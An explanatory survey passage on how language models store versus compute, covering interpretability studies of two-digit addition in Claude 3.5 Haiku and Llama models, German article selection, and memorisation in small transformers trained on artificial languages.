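This is weaker evidence than the curves for modular addition. A low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model stored it, because a model can also predict text it has never seen. Li and colleagues also concentrated on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly, and grouped them by when it began to do so consistently, so each group's score would rise at about that time however the model learned. Their other finding doesn't depend on this grouping. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many component networks. The routes for different passages became more alike after the loss on those passages had levelled off, so the model was still reorganising itself.

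*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines five points of English grammar in much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. It divides the test examples by the models' exposure to them in the training text, instead of using the usual division into training and unseen examples. Accuracy consistently became high first on the group that stands in for training examples. But the paper notes that the models may already have met the relevant rule elsewhere. The delay on the other group could then mean that the models took longer to apply a rule to less familiar wording, rather than that they first stored sentences and later replaced them with a rule.

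## How large language models do arithmetic and apply rules

Unlike the networks that learned only addition modulo 113, a general language model learns to add while it learns to predict all kinds of text. Researchers who have looked inside such models have found something between looking up whole sums in a table and adding column by column, and they disagree about what to call it.

### Two paths to 95

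In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. A language model's units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute that approximately reproduces what the units do, using far more components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then worked out which active features contributed to which others in producing the answer, and ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see when each feature was active.

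"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that, when adding 36 and 59, the model works out the sum's approximate size and its last digit separately. For the size, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

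This method has no carry, so it uses the size estimate to choose among numbers with the right last digit. Those numbers are ten apart, so the estimate must be within 5 of the right answer. Estimating from the tens digits alone would be too crude. The middle of the thirties is 34.5 and the middle of the fifties is 54.5, which gives an estimate of 89, and the nearest number ending in 5 is then 85 instead of 95. The researchers found size features at more than one level of precision. A machine that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten in either direction, whereas a machine that carries but sometimes drops a carry would give only answers that are too low when it does so.

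To test the account, the researchers reversed the activation of one group of features at a time in the model itself. Reversing the feature for the 6 in 36 shut down the digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. Reversing the feature for the 9 in 59 produced 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiments are better evidence that the two paths are largely separate than of what each path does when part of it is missing. The features also only approximate the output of the model's units, with a normalised error of about 22% in the largest set the researchers trained for this model.

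The network needs an intermediate lookup step that recognises particular pairs of digits, because no single unit can detect that two digits add up to 5. A unit here adds separate contributions from the two digits and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. The contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So a unit that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

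### One digit table, many uses

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no addition problem. One is a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model was about to predict that one starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36).

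The researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 while the model was processing this reference, and its prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. As in the carry test, the researchers knew which wrong answer to expect. The model had probably learned most of what it knows about journal volumes from text that never mentions addition, so a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help it predict the year.

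The model can also use a sum without printing it. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it produces 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and the model then uses the 9 as an intermediate result.

Claude described its own method differently. When asked for the sum in one word and then for a brief explanation, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the one-word answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts that explain the column method, and it learned to add by predicting sums. Its explanation is therefore not evidence that it carries, though this conclusion does not extend to steps that a model writes out before it answers.

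### A bag of heuristics

In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J use their own units to add, subtract, multiply and divide. They first used interchange interventions to find which components mattered. A few attention heads copied information about the numbers to the last position in the prompt, where units in the middle and late layers produced the answer.

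In Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Many responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active in subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the score of 158 but also those of 157 and 170. Other units responded to other properties, such as the first number being even. The model produced the right answer because more units raised its score than raised the score of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one such pattern, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60%.

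When everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation, the circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, where the whole model scores 1. Faithfulness compares the right answer's score with the highest score the model gives any output. Unlike accuracy, it gives almost full credit when the right answer's score is just below the highest.

Two further experiments tested the heuristics. In the first, the researchers switched off all the units of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In the second, they switched off, for each problem, units whose patterns the problem fitted. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of heuristic units whose patterns it did not fit. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the fitting units per layer was enough to bring accuracy close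 to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems for which it had too few heuristics, but it had slightly more on average for the problems it got wrong than for the ones it got right. The units supported the right answer more strongly when the model answered correctly, but the difference was small in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

They also followed Pythia through training and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually and showed no sign of having replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the earliest version they analysed, from step 23,000 of 143,000, was the first that did arithmetic well, so they would have missed any earlier phase in which the model only stored answers.

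### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how models represent single numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. In each model, the state for a number *a* is roughly a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This resembles a helix, which combines a line with one circle, but it has four circles instead of one.

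One can add numbers in this form by adding their positions on the line and their angles on each circle:

| Part | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Circle of 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | A multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Less than 100 |

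Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10 but only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, where a little noise makes 95 look like 94 or 96. The large circle and the line therefore give a number's rough size, and the small circles give its exact last digit. The line alone would be enough if it were perfectly precise, and Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly suggest that the circles help because the models' linear representation is noisy.

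They tested the helix by changing the first number in a sum. The model received, say, 20 + 59, and they replaced its state for 20 with their formula's version of the state for 36. If the formula keeps what the model uses, the score of 95 should rise. These are the average rises in GPT-J, each in the layer where it was largest:

| Replacement for the first number's state | Rise in the score of the new right answer |
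|---|---|
| The real state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix produces 86% of the effect of the real state. A flexible enough formula could fit anything, so the researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and that helix had no such effect. The original helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so it probably leaves out something needed for those tasks.

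In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model got 80% of the test problems right when the researchers left about 1% of the units unchanged and held the rest at their averages. When they replaced the inputs to that 1% with combinations of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

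Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the clock algorithm, after the one in the small modular networks. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into a third, and they suppose that it uses the angle-addition identities. They have shown only the representations before and after the addition. These could also fit the pizza procedure, which also turns the angles for two numbers into an angle for their sum.

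### Where the accounts differ

The titles seem to contradict each other largely because the studies looked at different things. One study finds no algorithm, while the other finds trigonometry in two of the same models. A unit that follows a wave with a period of 10 and is active only near its peak responds to sums ending in, for example, 4, 5 or 6, so when plotted alone it looks like a rule about last digits. A unit with a period of 100 looks like a rule about size. Anthropic's researchers found features similar to both, and regarded their results as broadly in line with the bag of heuristics and as a rougher version of the clock. They also found features that simple waves don't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

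The accounts disagree about how uniform the process is. Suppose a researcher takes the state for 36 and moves it to the positions for 37 on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, but leaves the circle of 100 and the line unchanged. If the model uses one procedure that rotates all numbers in the same way, the answer to 36 + 59 should become 96, and the same change should raise the answer by 1 for nearly every other number whose last digit is below 9. If the model relies on a collection of separately learned rules, the change should work for some numbers and fail for others in no regular pattern. All three studies have good average scores, which are compatible with either account.

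### Is a bag of shortcuts a store?

Haiku's digit path can still count as computing, because the column method taught in schools also relies on a small table of digit sums. Neither Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 nor the Llama unit for answers between 150 and 180 holds the answer to any particular problem. The lookup feature applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders, while an entry in the full table applies to one. The Llama unit covers more than 25,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000.

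Such broad rules can also combine to determine an exact answer. Ten detectors for the last digit and twenty for the range (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) could together identify any sum from 0 to 198. If every detector were reliable, the collection would be a correct procedure for adding two numbers below 100, even if it bore little resemblance to the method taught in school.

The argument for calling it storage is that the model has to learn each rule separately in training, with no guarantee that the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues call their units memorised heuristics for this reason, and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. GPT-J gets about one in five of the two-digit sums wrong, whereas the carrying machine makes no such errors.

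The carrying machine can also repeat its tens step for longer numbers, but it is less clear that the language models have a step they can repeat. In these experiments each number was a single token, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which receives every digit as a separate token, must need some further method to combine the digits. The evidence supports the claim that these models compute sums of small numbers, with some errors, by combining stored facts about parts of the problem, but not that they have a general method for addition. The results cover only models from 2024 or earlier, answering at once without written steps or tools.

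### Cutting out the weights that recite

Also in 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate storing from computing in a model's connection strengths. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the model's error grows as one moves the connection strengths in a given direction. The average error grows quickly in directions that many texts depend on, but hardly changes in directions that only a few memorised passages depend on, though the error on those passages may jump. The researchers removed the directions in which the average error changed least.

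The edited language models recited much less memorised text. They also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but kept most of their ability to reason logically and answer questions from a passage in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic relies on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the individual sums.

A feature for 6 and 9 is inactive in most text, so the directions it depends on would look flat on average even though it helps with hundreds of sums. Losing arithmetic along with recitation therefore shows that both rely on rarely used parts of the network, not that the model had been looking up whole sums. Arithmetic may also be more fragile than logical reasoning, because slight damage can change a digit and make the whole answer wrong but often leaves a logical conclusion intact.

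### German articles

Grammar raises the same question, and the German word for "the" is a convenient example because a small table gives the complete rule:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

To choose an article by rule, a speaker needs to know the noun's gender and its case, which depends on the noun's role in the sentence. A model could instead learn which articles tend to appear with which words. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

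The researchers altered the models' connection strengths instead of their activations. For a sentence with its article hidden, they calculated how training would adjust the connections to favour the right article, and how it would adjust them to favour a particular wrong one. They trained a small additional network to combine many differences between these two adjustments into a single pattern of changes, such as one that turns "der" into "die" where a feminine noun is in the genitive. They also trained it to leave all other combinations of gender and case unchanged. They then applied a small amount of the change and looked at where "die" became more likely.

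If a model tracks gender and case, a change learned from particular combinations of the two should affect only those combinations or grammatically related ones. If the model links words to contexts directly, the change may affect any context where "der" is the usual article. In GermanBERT, a change learned from the feminine genitive and accusative raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive and by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, which shares neither the gender nor the case. On text without articles, the rise was 0.18 points. The effects are small because the researchers accepted only changes that preserved at least 99% of the model's general performance.

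Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 connections that each change affected most. For changes between the same two articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlaps averaged between 75% and 90%, depending on the articles. For control changes that involved different articles, the figure was 38.9%. They conclude that the models do not encode the articles strictly by rule and rely at least partly on memorised associations.

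The results could also come from a model that works out gender and case perfectly. Such a model would still need some part that produces the word "der", and all three settings in the table where "der" is right could share it. A change to that part would affect all three and involve many of the same connections. Similarly, bending the part of a carrying machine that prints a 5 would spoil every answer containing a 5, but the machine would still carry. The control group doesn't rule this out, because its changes involved different words and so would use different output parts. The experiment is better evidence that the settings share machinery than that the model lacks a rule.

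The evidence is also less uniform than the conclusion. Many effects did follow gender or case. For the change from "der" to "die" learned in the nominative, the largest model, a version of Llama, did not show the clearest kind of spillover. Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less here, but they had to add a special output component to Llama and one other model, which makes the comparison uncertain. A simpler test of the rule would introduce an invented noun with its article in one sentence and check whether the model chooses the right article in another case, since it can have no stored associations for a new word.

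### Rules first, storage later

Small networks that grok memorise their training sums before they learn to add. Morris and colleagues, who estimated how many bits a parameter can hold, proposed that language models follow a similar order, memorising until they reach capacity and only then generalising. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the reverse order in small transformers trained on artificial languages.

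One of their languages has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of the classes A to E, in that order, and a word from class U at the beginning or the end. Classes A to E allow 100,000 sequences, and the networks trained on half of them. This design allows storage to be measured exactly. A network that has learned nothing needs 6 × log<sub>2</sub>60 = 35.44 bits to specify a sentence. One that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, needs log<sub>2</sub>(2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) = 20.93 bits. If a network needs fewer than that for the training sentences, it must have stored something about them. It can save at most one bit per sentence on average, because the training data contains half of all the grammatical sentences.

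In all three networks, the loss on training sentences and on new ones fell together towards 20.93 bits, so the networks learned the grammar first. The smallest network stayed near that value, but the two larger ones later fell below it on the training sentences and got worse on new ones. By the end, the largest gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost every new one.

The counting argument fits this pattern well. Recording which of the 100,000 sequences were in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. By the usual formula, the three networks have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest network could hold only a small part of the list, the middle one could barely hold all of it, and the largest could hold several times as much.

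Wang and colleagues also tested how networks handle representations that fall between those of the words they know. In another artificial language, words of class M always come before words of class N. The researchers averaged the internal representations of all the M words and put the result, which matched no actual word, into a sentence. Early in training, the networks predicted an N word after it, as they would after a real M word. Late in training, the largest network still usually predicted an N word after a real M word but no longer did so after the average, so its knowledge now covered only the individual words, not the whole class.

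These results are compatible with the findings on grokking. Wang and colleagues trained without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues say favours the general procedure. The grammar is also easy to learn, because each word appears in thousands of training sentences that show its class. Whether a network memorises examples before or after it learns a rule seems to depend on how quickly the data reveals the rule and on what training rewards afterwards. The networks went through the training data for the six-class language about 128 times. Large language models seldom see a passage that often, so they may never reach the stage at which these networks lost the rule.
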